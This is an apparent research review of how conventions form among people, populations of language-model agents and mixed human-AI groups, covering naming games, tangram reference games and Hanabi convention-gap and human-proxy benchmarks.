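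A settled convention is hard to dislodge. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people in ten groups. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and on average only 6% of the other players had switched by the end. In the other five, they made up 25–31%, and most of the group adopted the new name. In one case, a single extra confederate determined whether the group switched. Centola and colleagues don't expect the threshold to be 25% everywhere. Their model predicts a lower one when people remember fewer past encounters, for example.

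If copies of an AI system never adjusted to people, they would act as a committed minority of this kind, and enough of them could change a human convention instead of learning it.

### Populations of language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 copies of the same model play the game. They used three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. Each agent chose one of ten letters, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters but didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

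All the groups agreed on a letter. Three of the four models did so by "population round" 15, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds.

This may not be faster than the human groups, because the rounds may differ in length. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), a later study of the same kind of game, counts as many pairings in a round as there are agents, so each agent plays twice per round on average. If Flint Ashery and colleagues counted the same way, their agents needed about 30 encounters each, more than people needed, with only ten letters to choose from.

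The letters should all have had an equal chance of winning, but some won much more often than others. Part of the cause was simple favouritism: when the whole alphabet was available, groups always settled on A. But a preference could also develop in a group whose members had none at the start. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8% of its first moves, which is no different from chance. The bias appeared in how it handled mixed evidence:

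- An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time.
- An agent with the mirror-image history, Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q next only 45% of the time.

If the letters had been interchangeable for the model, these two figures would have been equal. By the third encounter, agents were choosing M 56% of the time, and the lead grew in later encounters. A developer who tested only one agent's first move therefore could not have predicted which convention a group of them would adopt.

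The same bias affected how easily a committed minority could overturn a convention. The required minority ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group was using. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without a minority pushing them.

### Could the models be remembering the experiment?

The human naming game is well known, and descriptions of it are probably in the models' training data. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the agents may simply have reproduced the published result from that data. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked what they resembled. Most identified a coordination game and the best strategy, which is to repeat a successful choice, but fewer predicted how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg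 also object that the rule that players discard all other names after a match makes agreement almost automatic.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that this rule explains how two agents agree but not how a whole group does. If every pair stuck to its first successful name, different pairs would stick to different names. The researchers also asked models whether they were facing one opponent or a population, and the answer was always one opponent. A model reproducing published accounts of a group reaching agreement would presumably have answered that it faced a population. It would also have ignored committed minorities, since the best move in an established convention is to keep to it.

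Given the reply, a memorised script is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the models could still be recalling the individual moves, in which case quick agreement would be weak evidence of how fast a model can learn an unfamiliar custom.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested this by changing the experiments. The benchmark covers twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and several classic games besides the naming game. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Refusing normally earns nothing, but Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that it earned 40 points. Only one model then refused the offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Another began refusing offers of 30 or less, roughly the threshold people use in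 the ordinary game, so it lost points by accepting offers of 33 and 37.

Bin Tareaf rewarded agents in the naming game for mismatches instead of matches and reports that conventions still formed. This counts as a sign of robustness in the benchmark, but it is also a reason for doubt, because agents responding to the payoffs should have stopped matching.

The most revealing change was to the list of names. Ten of the twelve models usually formed a convention in the ordinary game, and six did so within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the benchmark could detect one. For the five of those six with full records, Bin Tareaf found that the agents matched on the first name in the list in every one of the first twenty interactions. They didn't need to negotiate because they had all received the same list in the same order.

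Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the names in its own random order. Seven of the eight models tested this way still agreed in every run, although most took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs, and those took 14 to 24 times as long. Most models still agreed on the name they had chosen with the fixed list, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its position.

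Even with shuffled lists, the models that agreed were 2 to 28 times faster than the classical computer model, which needed a median of 2,076 interactions. They weren't necessarily faster than people. If all 24 people in Centola and Baronchelli's groups played in every round, each round had 12 interactions and the groups agreed after about 240 to 264 interactions.

| Group of 24 | Interactions before agreement | Encounters per player |
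|---|---|---|
| People, any name allowed | 240–264 | 20–22 |
| Five of the fastest models, ten names in shuffled order | 75–129 | 6–11 |
| Gemma-2, ten names in shuffled order | 250 | 21 |
| Classical computer model | 2,076 | 173 |

People were therefore about eight times faster than the classical model too. The figures in the table aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different tests for agreement and the language models had only ten names to choose from. The classical model is also an unreliable baseline, because a version of it was about as fast as the language models in Flint Ashery and colleagues' study.

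Bin Tareaf could estimate tipping points for seven models, and none fell within the 21–25% range that the benchmark gives for humans. Two models switched conventions with a minority of 20%, and five only with a minority of at least 30%. Small changes in presentation could matter more than these differences. Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of its ordinary runs, but in none when its character description was given as a table instead of a sentence. These results don't show how the largest current models would behave.

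### Memory and who meets whom

Agents need some record of past encounters to form a convention. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had groups of ten agents choose among made-up words. Without a record of their partners' choices, none of 45 groups ended in agreement. With a record, every group of identical models agreed at some point, but not all stayed in agreement. Qwen2.5-14B still agreed at the end of only 6 of 18 runs, while the smaller 7B and larger 32B versions did so in all 18.

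Agents that remember more past encounters can coordinate less well. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) arranged 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each had three neighbours. In well-connected networks, agents that remembered two encounters matched their partners 99.6% of the time by the end, compared with 85.2% for agents that remembered ten. The agents with longer memories were still reacting to choices their neighbours had given up.

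In networks made of tight clusters, by contrast, agents with a longer memory settled down faster, but into several local conventions. Agents that remembered ten encounters took 190 interactions, compared with 926 for agents that remembered two. Agents that linked two clusters did worst because they kept meeting neighbours with different habits. An AI system that serves many separate groups of people could be in the same position.

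The choice of partners also matters. Saab and Abdallah built mixed groups from four models and, in some runs, paired only agents whose preferences were already similar. Of the 126 such runs in which agents had a memory, 21 ended in agreement, compared with 78 when partners were random, the number of conversations was the same and participation was more equal. Some mixed groups stayed divided even though the models met often and each could reach agreement with its own copies, so repeated exposure to another model's convention does not always lead an agent to adopt it.

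### Two agents inventing a code

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents a task based on Lewis's signalling game. It is harder than a naming game because the agents have to convey meaning. The sender sees four coloured shapes and has to identify one of them with a short string of meaningless letters. The receiver sees the same four shapes and the string, and guesses which shape the sender meant. There are eight possible shapes in all, and both agents learn the right answer after every round.

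The table shows how often the receiver guessed correctly with three kinds of memory. Guessing at random would give 25%.

| What each agent could consult | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 51–100 | Rounds 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its last 20 rounds | 40% | 55% | 66% |
| The same, plus private notes that it rewrote each round | 55% | 59% | 65% |
| The same, plus a shared table of codes that had worked | 72% | 81% | 83% |

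These are averages from only three runs each, but they show slow progress. Two copies of one model, with immediate feedback and only eight things to name, still misunderstood each other about a third of the time after 150 rounds. The shared table helped most because neither agent had to work out the other's code from memory. Private notes did better with a different set of available strings, reaching 87%. A more rigid notebook with ten numbered slots did worse than no notebook because out-of-date entries piled up.

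### How people build names for odd shapes

Research on pairs of people mostly uses repeated reference games, in which two partners see the same set of pictures. One partner, the director, describes a picture, and the other, the matcher, has to find it. The pictures are usually tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces, and each comes up several times. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs used the game in a well-known study in 1986, and Robert Hawkins and colleagues have since run it online. A director might begin with "someone kneeling, facing left, with both arms stretched out" and shorten this to "the kneeler" a few rounds later, which works because both partners remember the longer description.

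*Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) found this shortening among 163 pairs of people, who used fewer words for figures that kept coming back. Accuracy also rose, from 78% to 96% over six rounds, in a set of human games that *TRACE* (2026) describes. People in pairs therefore need only a few mentions of a figure to settle on a name for it, far fewer than the twenty or so encounters a group needs. They are faster because they keep the same partner and can say what they mean.

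At first, models did not form these conventions by themselves. In 2024, Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi adapted the game for models that handle images and found that the models could follow a partner's shortened descriptions but didn't shorten their own. *TRACE* also reports a 2025 test of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, in which pairs of agents did not form conventions comparable to people's.

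### The same model with a copy and with a person

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and pairs made up of a person and GPT-5. The partners took turns as director over 50 rounds, divided into five blocks in which each of ten tangrams came up once. The 109 human participants were students, and nobody told them whether their partner was a person.

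| Pair | Correct in first block | Correct by the end | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 by the end |

The copies of GPT-5 learned very fast. They made many mistakes at first, but reached 86% accuracy in the second block and were almost perfect by the fourth. GPT-5 did worse with a human partner, and was still failing in about three rounds out of ten after each figure had come up five times. Its success with copies of itself therefore doesn't show that it is better than people at forming conventions.

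Part of the problem was that people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. In pairs of people, 68% of descriptions relied mostly on comparing the figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater. In pairs of GPT-5 agents, only 5% did, and the rest at least partly listed shapes and angles. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 then failed to use. When people gave the descriptions, they reused more of a description if it had worked the last time. GPT-5 also did this when paired with another GPT-5 agent, but not detectably when paired with a person.

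Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions short and shorten them as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 became slightly more accurate but stayed well below pairs of people. Copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well together, so the instructions hadn't damaged the model's ability to form conventions.

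The most likely explanation is that two copies of a model see the same things in a figure. If one calls it a leaping dancer, the other probably sees a dancer too, and one success is enough to fix the name. A person paired with a model may see a bird instead, and the two then have to find an interpretation that works for both before they can shorten their description. Copies can largely skip that step, so the number of rounds they need is a poor guide to how many a person and a model will need.

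The study tested one model from 2025 at a low reasoning setting, and newer models may do better. Jones and colleagues also mention an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which one agent always directed and pairs of agents got worse over time. The copies' success may therefore depend on the model or on taking turns, but the mixed pairs fell short in both studies.

### Training for shorter messages

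People shorten their descriptions partly because talking takes effort, while a language model has no such reason to be brief. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes a way to train models to be brief. A speaker model and a listener model play simulated reference games, in which both see the pictures and the history of the game. The training favours descriptions that lead the listener to the right picture and use few words. According to Jones and colleagues, models without this training failed to develop conventions, while those trained for both success and brevity developed them with human listeners. However, the model was always the speaker, so people had to learn its names for the pictures without it having to learn any of theirs.

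*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trains models on examples from natural human conversations, in which speakers shorten how they refer to things as they go. The trained models formed conventions significantly better in reference games, although they had not been trained on such games. This is encouraging for everyday use, because developers can't train a model on every task in which a person might coin a name. Neither method has yet been tried on the two-way test that GPT-5 failed.

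### Groups of people and models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and language-model agents into the same groups of 24. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model from 2025. In each of 40 rounds, random partners separately described the same tangram, then saw each other's descriptions and a similarity score. Chen and colleagues measured agreement by the average similarity of everyone's final descriptions.

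| Agents among the 24 | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

Three agents slightly helped the group agree. Eight or twelve made agreement harder, because neither the people nor the agents fully adapted to the other. With eighteen agents, the group agreed again but adopted the agents' style of description. The human-led descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the agent-led ones used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". People in the groups with the most agents were less satisfied with the final description, even though they had come to use it.

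With eight or more agents, the people also moved further towards the agents' way of describing the figure than the agents moved towards theirs. The agents began with similar descriptions because of their shared training, and changed them less from round to round than the people did. That consistency should have made each agent easier to predict, but it also gave the group two rival conventions. When Chen and colleagues replaced the eight agents with a smaller model whose wording was less consistent, agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

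These results come from small numbers of participants. The group with eighteen agents had only six people, and the one with three agents can't show much about how agents behave. The game also rewarded similar wording without checking whether anyone could have used it to pick out the right figure.

Chen and colleagues tried to change the balance by giving the eight agents different instructions. Agents told to stick to their own wording lowered agreement by a further 10%. Agents told to adopt their partners' wording had less influence on the ideas in the final description, but did not increase the group's agreement.

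## Records of human Hanabi games as a yardstick

People who join an established group usually have to learn its conventions. The website hanab.live, where people play Hanabi online, has records of such a group. The site's public logs contain every card and every move, so researchers can compare the literal content of each hint with what the other player did next.

### Conventions that players write down

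The site's players share a system of conventions that a club called the H-Group developed and teaches. According to its *About* page, the club began in February 2016, finds teammates through the site and a chat server, and started documenting its conventions as the list got longer. The club sometimes changes or adds a convention and announces this to its members. On its *Intro & Warning* page, it advises new players to skip the full reference, read a beginner's guide and start playing.

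Suppose Alice gives Bob a hint. Under the rules in H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, Bob interprets it like this:

1. He finds the card that the hint is mainly about. New cards go on the left of his hand, and the oldest card that nobody has hinted, called the *chop*, is the one he would normally discard next. If the hint touches the chop, it is mainly about the chop. Otherwise, it is about the leftmost newly hinted card.
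2. He decides whether to play that card or keep it. A hint that touches the chop may be a warning not to discard it, but only if the card could be one worth saving, such as a 5 or the last copy of a card the team needs. Any other hint normally promises that the card is playable now.
3. He assumes that any other cards the hint touched will be useful later. This is the good-touch principle.

The good-touch principle lets a hint convey more. If Alice tells Bob that he has three 1s, he can assume that they are different colours and all still needed, so he can play them one after another without learning their colours. In return, Alice has to avoid hinting at useless or duplicate cards.

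A harder convention, the *finesse*, uses a hint about one card to get a player to play another. Suppose every stack is at 1 and Alice points out a single 3 in Bob's hand, which isn't on his chop. The hint means that the 3 is playable, but a 2 has to be played first. Bob sees no 2 in Alice's hand, so it must be in his own. If none of his hinted cards could be a 2, he plays his leftmost unhinted card.

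An outsider could perhaps work out the finesse, but other H-Group conventions are harder to guess. For example, a player who plays hinted 1s in an unexpected order is telling the next player to keep the card they were about to discard.

Different conventions would also work. Another system, *Contextual Conventions for 2P No Variant Hanabi*, keeps the good-touch principle but protects the four rightmost cards of each starting hand. A player who had to discard at the start would discard the leftmost card, while an H-Group player would discard the rightmost. If one partner used this system and the other used H-Group's, each could waste hints on cards that were in no danger and fail to save cards that the other was about to discard.

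Experienced players don't apply these conventions mechanically. In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) describes playing harder variants of the game, where following existing conventions too rigidly no longer works.

### The convention gap

Fukushima and colleagues calculate the convention gap by subtracting the actual failure rate from the one that the literal evidence predicts:

Convention gap = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *p̂*ᵢ − (1/*N*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ

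Here *N* is the number of cards played. *p̂*ᵢ is the literal failure probability of play *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it didn't.

In the worked example from *The Convention Gap*, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that its rank is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. The player counts the copies that could still be in their hand:

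| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies unseen | Playable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made 800 such plays and 100 failed, the failure rate would be 12.5%, which is 50 percentage points below the literal probability.

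In this example, the other cards in the hand had no hints. When they do, the calculation has to cover the whole hand, because a hint that identifies one card as the last red 2 also shows that no other card is that red 2.

### What a gap proves

If a partner picked one of the player's cards at random and named its colour or rank, the choice of hint wouldn't depend on which cards were useful. Every deal that fits the record of the game would remain equally likely, so the literal probabilities would be exactly right. Over many games, cards would fail as often as predicted, however the player decided which ones to play.

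Fukushima and colleagues prove that if the shuffle is fair and the player uses only the record of the game, a nonzero gap in the long run means the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some way beyond the hints' literal content. They checked this by simulating partners that choose hints at random, and the gap was −0.01 points over about two million plays.

A gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention. In another simulation, one program tended to hint playable cards and its partner followed a fixed rule of playing the newest of the cards just hinted. The gap was 15.5 points, even though neither program had learned anything about the other. Human players may also pick up information missing from the record, such as a long pause before a hint or a remark in the chat.

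A gap of zero also does not prove that hints had no implied meaning. GPT-5.4's gap was close to zero because it took so few risks. Gains and losses can cancel out too. When a level-1 off-belief agent, which reads hints literally, played with a level-5 one, its overall gap was 0.1 points because small positive gaps on hinted cards offset a gap of −19.5 points on unhinted ones.

### People, AI partners and pairs of programs

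Fukushima and colleagues drew their human sample from the 1,500 most recent standard two-player games that hanab.live listed on 21 February 2026. They removed unfinished games and the bots they could identify, which left 425 games and 155 players. They compared these games with both older records of people playing with AI partners and new simulations of seven rule-based programs.

| Whose plays | Number of plays | Predicted to fail | Failed | Gap (points) |
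|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based programs with each other | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

In the human pairs, cards failed about a sixth as often as the literal evidence predicted. If the players had always played the card with the lowest literal risk on the same turns, 15.6% would have failed. They chose cards with higher literal risk and failed only a third as often, so they must have known something beyond the literal evidence.

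The sample leaves out abandoned games, which could bias it if players tend to quit when things go badly. But the abandoned games with usable records had a gap of 28.5 points, so leaving them out doesn't explain the large result.

The figure for pairs of programs is much less informative than it looks, because about 82% of their plays were certain to succeed, so the gap on those plays had to be zero. The programs are also simple lists of rules, mostly from 2017 or earlier, so their result is not evidence of what a modern agent could do. Two machines can have a large gap, as the off-belief agents show.

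The two groups of people played on different platforms, and those on hanab.live came from a community that teaches conventions, so the drop from 26.2 to 16.4 points does not isolate the effect of having a machine for a partner. Comparing people from the same experiment who played with different AI partners is more useful.

### Three partners, one group of people

That comparison uses 2,040 games from an experiment that Eger and colleagues published in 2017, in which 228 people played with one of three programs, chosen at random for each game. Fukushima and colleagues replayed the records and calculated the gap for the cards people played with each partner.

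| AI partner | How it plays | Predicted to fail | Failed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Chooses hints by what it wants the person to do, and reads the person's hints the same way | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | Chooses hints the same way, but plays only cards it knows are playable | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | Hints a playable card if it can, otherwise any card, and names the colour or rank at random | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

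People took similar literal risks with all three partners, but their cards failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full, because Full and Intentional chose hints whose obvious reading was the right one. When people played a card straight after a hint, it failed about 8% of the time with either of these programs and 31% of the time with Outer. Yet Outer's hints contained slightly more information than the other programs' hints, each ruling out an average of 39% of the remaining possibilities for the person's hand.

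This is probably the study's most useful finding for people who need to predict their partner. A newcomer can guess the rule "It pointed to this card, so I should play it", and it usually works with Full or Intentional. Outer provides more facts, but people can't rely on its hints to mean the same thing each time.

Two participants made 53% of the human plays, while half of the participants played no more than two games. Leaving out those two people only reduces the difference between Full and Outer from 17.9 points to 17.6. The difference also appears within individuals. Among people who had played at least three games with both of the partners being compared, the gap was larger with Full than with Outer for all 22, and larger with Intentional than with Outer for 20 of 21.

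People's hints carried implied meanings for the programs too. Full played many uncertain cards and had a gap of 16.9 points on its own plays, which suggests that people's hints tended to point to playable cards. Intentional almost never played uncertain cards, yet its teams had the highest average score, 12.1 out of 25, so a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean better play.

When people with AI partners played an unhinted card, they failed 84% of the time, compared with the 72% predicted from the literal evidence. In human pairs, players failed 22% of the time, compared with a prediction of 69%. A program that points out playable cards leaves the unplayable ones unhinted, so an unhinted card is less likely to be playable than it seems. The records don't show why people played these cards, but anyone expecting a finesse would have been wrong.

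### What off-belief agents learn and what they miss

Fukushima and Puphal compare the human games with those of off-belief agents. An agent at each level interprets past moves as if an agent one level lower had made them. The agents below played with copies of themselves.

| Player | Predicted to fail | Failed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
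| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |

Higher levels play cards that look riskier but fail less often than level 1. Most of the increase comes from the rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable. At level 5, 40% of plays come right after a colour hint that touched the card. Going by the literal evidence, 41% of these plays should fail, but fewer than 1% do. People show almost the same gap here, 40.9 points compared with 40.3.

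The agents therefore arrived at one of the most common human conventions without seeing any human games. This is probably because of how Hanabi is structured: hints are scarce and usually best used on playable cards. This kind of convention is much easier to rediscover than one that depends on an arbitrary choice, such as which end of the hand to discard from.

The largest remaining difference is in hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. About 4% of human plays came right after such a hint, compared with 0.5% for level 5. In 193 cases, people played a completely unhinted card after a colour hint to another card. Based on the literal evidence, 69.6% of these cards should have failed, but only 5.7% did, which fits the finesse convention. Level 5 rarely made this play, and when it did, its failure rate was only about 6 percentage points below the literal prediction.

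Level 5 still averages 24.16 with a copy of itself, compared with 18.52 in the human games. The human average is lower partly because teams that lost all their lives scored 0. An agent can therefore play extremely well without being able to follow a convention that its human partner may use. If a person tried a finesse with a level-5 agent, the agent might play the card that the hint touched and lose a life.

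Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief training may be unable to produce the finesse. None of the lower levels used a hint about one card to mean another, so the levels built on them would not either. They offer this as one interpretation and did not train a new agent to test it.

Pairings of different levels show what happens when only one partner uses a convention. Level 5 plays a card after a colour hint even when the hint comes from a level-1 partner and may only identify the colour. These plays fail 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when both partners are level 5. Levels 1 and 5 average 19.33 points together, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scores with a copy of itself.

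A large gap doesn't show how much the team would lose without a convention. Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. The score fell by only 2 points because the agents often played the same card a turn later. When the agents could never play cards known only by colour, the score fell by 5.8 points.

The human results held up in a second collection of 1,752 games from the same community, with a gap of 27.6 points and a very similar pattern across situations. They also don't depend on partners knowing each other well. Pairs who appeared together only once, and rarely with anyone else, still had a gap of 22.1 points, though some may have met before the nine days that the first collection covers. A taught system should let strangers rely on each other's hints from the start, and this result fits that.

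### Building a stand-in for human players

Testing every new agent with experienced players would be slow and expensive, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained human proxies, which are agents that stand in for people in tests. They built the two-player proxies for their benchmark, AH2AC2, in two steps from 101,096 hanab.live games.

The first method was behavioural cloning, which predicted each move from everything the person had seen and done so far in the game. The clones played like people, but when paired with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives in 11% or 18% of games, depending on the version, often because they had reached a position unlike those in the records.

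Next, they let the clones practise by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. The training minimises

*L* = (1 − λ) *L*<sub>play</sub> + λ *D*(π<sub>clone</sub> ‖ π<sub>proxy</sub>).

*L*<sub>play</sub> is lower when the agent plays better. *D* measures how much the proxy's move probabilities differ from the clone's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dizdarević and colleagues used 0.3 for one proxy and 0.2 for the other. When they removed the penalty, the agent quickly lost the skills it had copied and coordinated poorly with both the proxies and the clones.

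The finished proxies average about 22.8 points with copies of themselves and almost never lose all their lives. They give hints about as often as people do. In games they haven't seen, their most likely move matches the person's actual move 63% of the time, and the person's move is among their top four 95% of the time. The clones matched slightly more often, so the extra practice made the proxies somewhat less humanlike. A 63% match isn't necessarily a poor result, because people often choose differently among several reasonable moves.

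### How other agents do with the proxies

Researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with the proxies but can't download the proxies, which makes it harder to train an agent specifically for the test. They can train agents on 1,858 two-player human games. The table shows the benchmark's first two-player results. A team that loses all its lives scores 0. The last column shows how badly the agent predicts people's moves, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes.

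| Agent | Average score | Median score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Clone with regularised self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | not tested |
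| DeepSeek-R1, not told | 5.43 | 0 | not tested |
| Clone alone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using any human data, even though level-5 off-belief agents did very badly with agents from most other training methods in Lucas and Allen's tests. This is probably because higher-level off-belief agents treat a colour hint as a signal to play, as people do, while many self-play agents use their own codes. An agent that does badly with other machines therefore won't necessarily do badly with people.

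Human data can still help if there is enough of it. One method is to train an agent to play well with a clone of human behaviour, much as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked. With the small public dataset, this method scored 19.41. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained the clone on all their games, the score rose to 22.59, almost as high as the proxies score with copies of themselves. The clone's own score of 2.12 is also low because it had few games to learn from, and clones trained on more games play far better.

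The table also shows that playing well with people is very different from playing like them. The clone by itself predicted human moves better than any other agent but had the lowest score. The best response to a clone was a good partner but predicted human moves very poorly. Other-Play's median of 19 is well above its average, which suggests that many games went well but a substantial share ended in complete failure, so a person playing one game with it wouldn't know which to expect.

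Telling DeepSeek-R1 the H-Group conventions nearly doubled its average score, but at least half of its games still scored 0. Knowing a written rule isn't enough if the model can't keep track of the cards or recognise when the rule applies. DeepSeek-R1 is from early 2025 and much weaker than current models, and it played only 100 games in each version of the test. In three-player games it averaged between 14 and 15 with or without the conventions and had the highest score, but Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player off-belief agent to compare it with.

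These scores are the first entries on a public leaderboard. According to the AH2AC2 blog, the site adds new results automatically, so later agents may have scored higher.

### Whom the proxies represent

All the games that Dizdarević and colleagues used follow H-Group conventions, though players combine these in different ways. The scores were also unusually high. The average in the two-player training set was 23.1, and no game scored 0, whereas 87 of the 425 finished games in Fukushima and colleagues' sample from the same site scored below 13. A proxy trained on the better games had few examples to learn from of how people play when a game is going badly, which is when an unfamiliar AI partner is most likely to confuse them. People who learned Hanabi with their family, or who use the rival two-player system, may also play quite differently from the proxies.

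The proxies may not reproduce everything H-Group players do. Fukushima and Puphal trained a simpler clone on 1,700 of the public games and paired it with a level-5 agent. The clone learned to play a card after a colour hint, but it did not learn the finesse. After colour hints that touched a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. Such plays are rare in the records, so a clone can match human moves well overall without learning them.

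This clone had far fewer games to learn from than the AH2AC2 proxies, and when Fukushima and Puphal cloned level-5 agents, the clones trained on more data kept more of the agents' conventions. The proxies may therefore have kept the finesse. If they haven't, the benchmark would reward an agent that never learned it either. The proxies also don't remember previous games, so they can't take into account that a partner misled them in the last one. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate test of their proxies is to have people play with them and compare this with playing with other people.

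## Experiments in which people play with AI partners

People who play with an AI system often adapt their play to it, which can hide how little the system adapts to them.

### The first scores with people

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues compared two kinds of Overcooked agent, one trained by self-play and the other trained to play with a model that imitated human players. The self-play agents did significantly worse when paired with that model. They also did worse with real people, but the difference was smaller, perhaps because people, unlike the model, can work around a partner's habits. Carroll and colleagues think the other agents did better because they adapted to the person's play. In a related experiment with simulated partners, a planning program that used a model of its partner did better only when the model matched that partner exactly, which no model of a real person does.

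In 2020, Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play in Hanabi with 20 members of a board game club who knew the game but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order. Teams that lost all their lives kept their points. Teams averaged 15.8 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.2 with the self-play bot, according to a survey of earlier results in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021).

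The self-play bot had already done well with machine partners, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random numbers, but it averaged less than half that with people. Passing this kind of cross-play test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will suit people. However, the human trial was small, and Siu and colleagues point out that it used only two shuffles of the deck.

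Two older trials tested hand-written agents based on theories of human conversation. *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017) tested the agent Intentional with 224 people. The survey lists its average score with people as 15.0, but the average in the records that Fukushima and colleagues later replayed is 12.1, so the two figures probably count games differently. *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams* (Liang, Proft and colleagues, 2019) tested an agent that also averaged about 15. The only significant result from the questionnaire in that study was that people were more likely to mistake this agent for a human, which doesn't show that they found it easier to predict.

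### Learning from one player's decisions

In 2021, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held a contest in which 21 people played two games with each of seven Hanabi agents. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winner, Cyclone, which averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an agent trained with off-belief learning.

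Cyclone gives each possible move a value,

*V*(*a*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *h*ₖ(*a*),

and picks the move with the highest one. Most of the *h*ₖ(*a*) are probabilities that move *a* will bring about some event *k*, such as playing a playable card, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that event. Suppose a safe discard has a weight of 0.1 and a successful play has a weight of 1. If Cyclone considers only these two events, a certain safe discard is worth 0.1 and a play with a 50% chance of success is worth 0.5, so it takes the risk.

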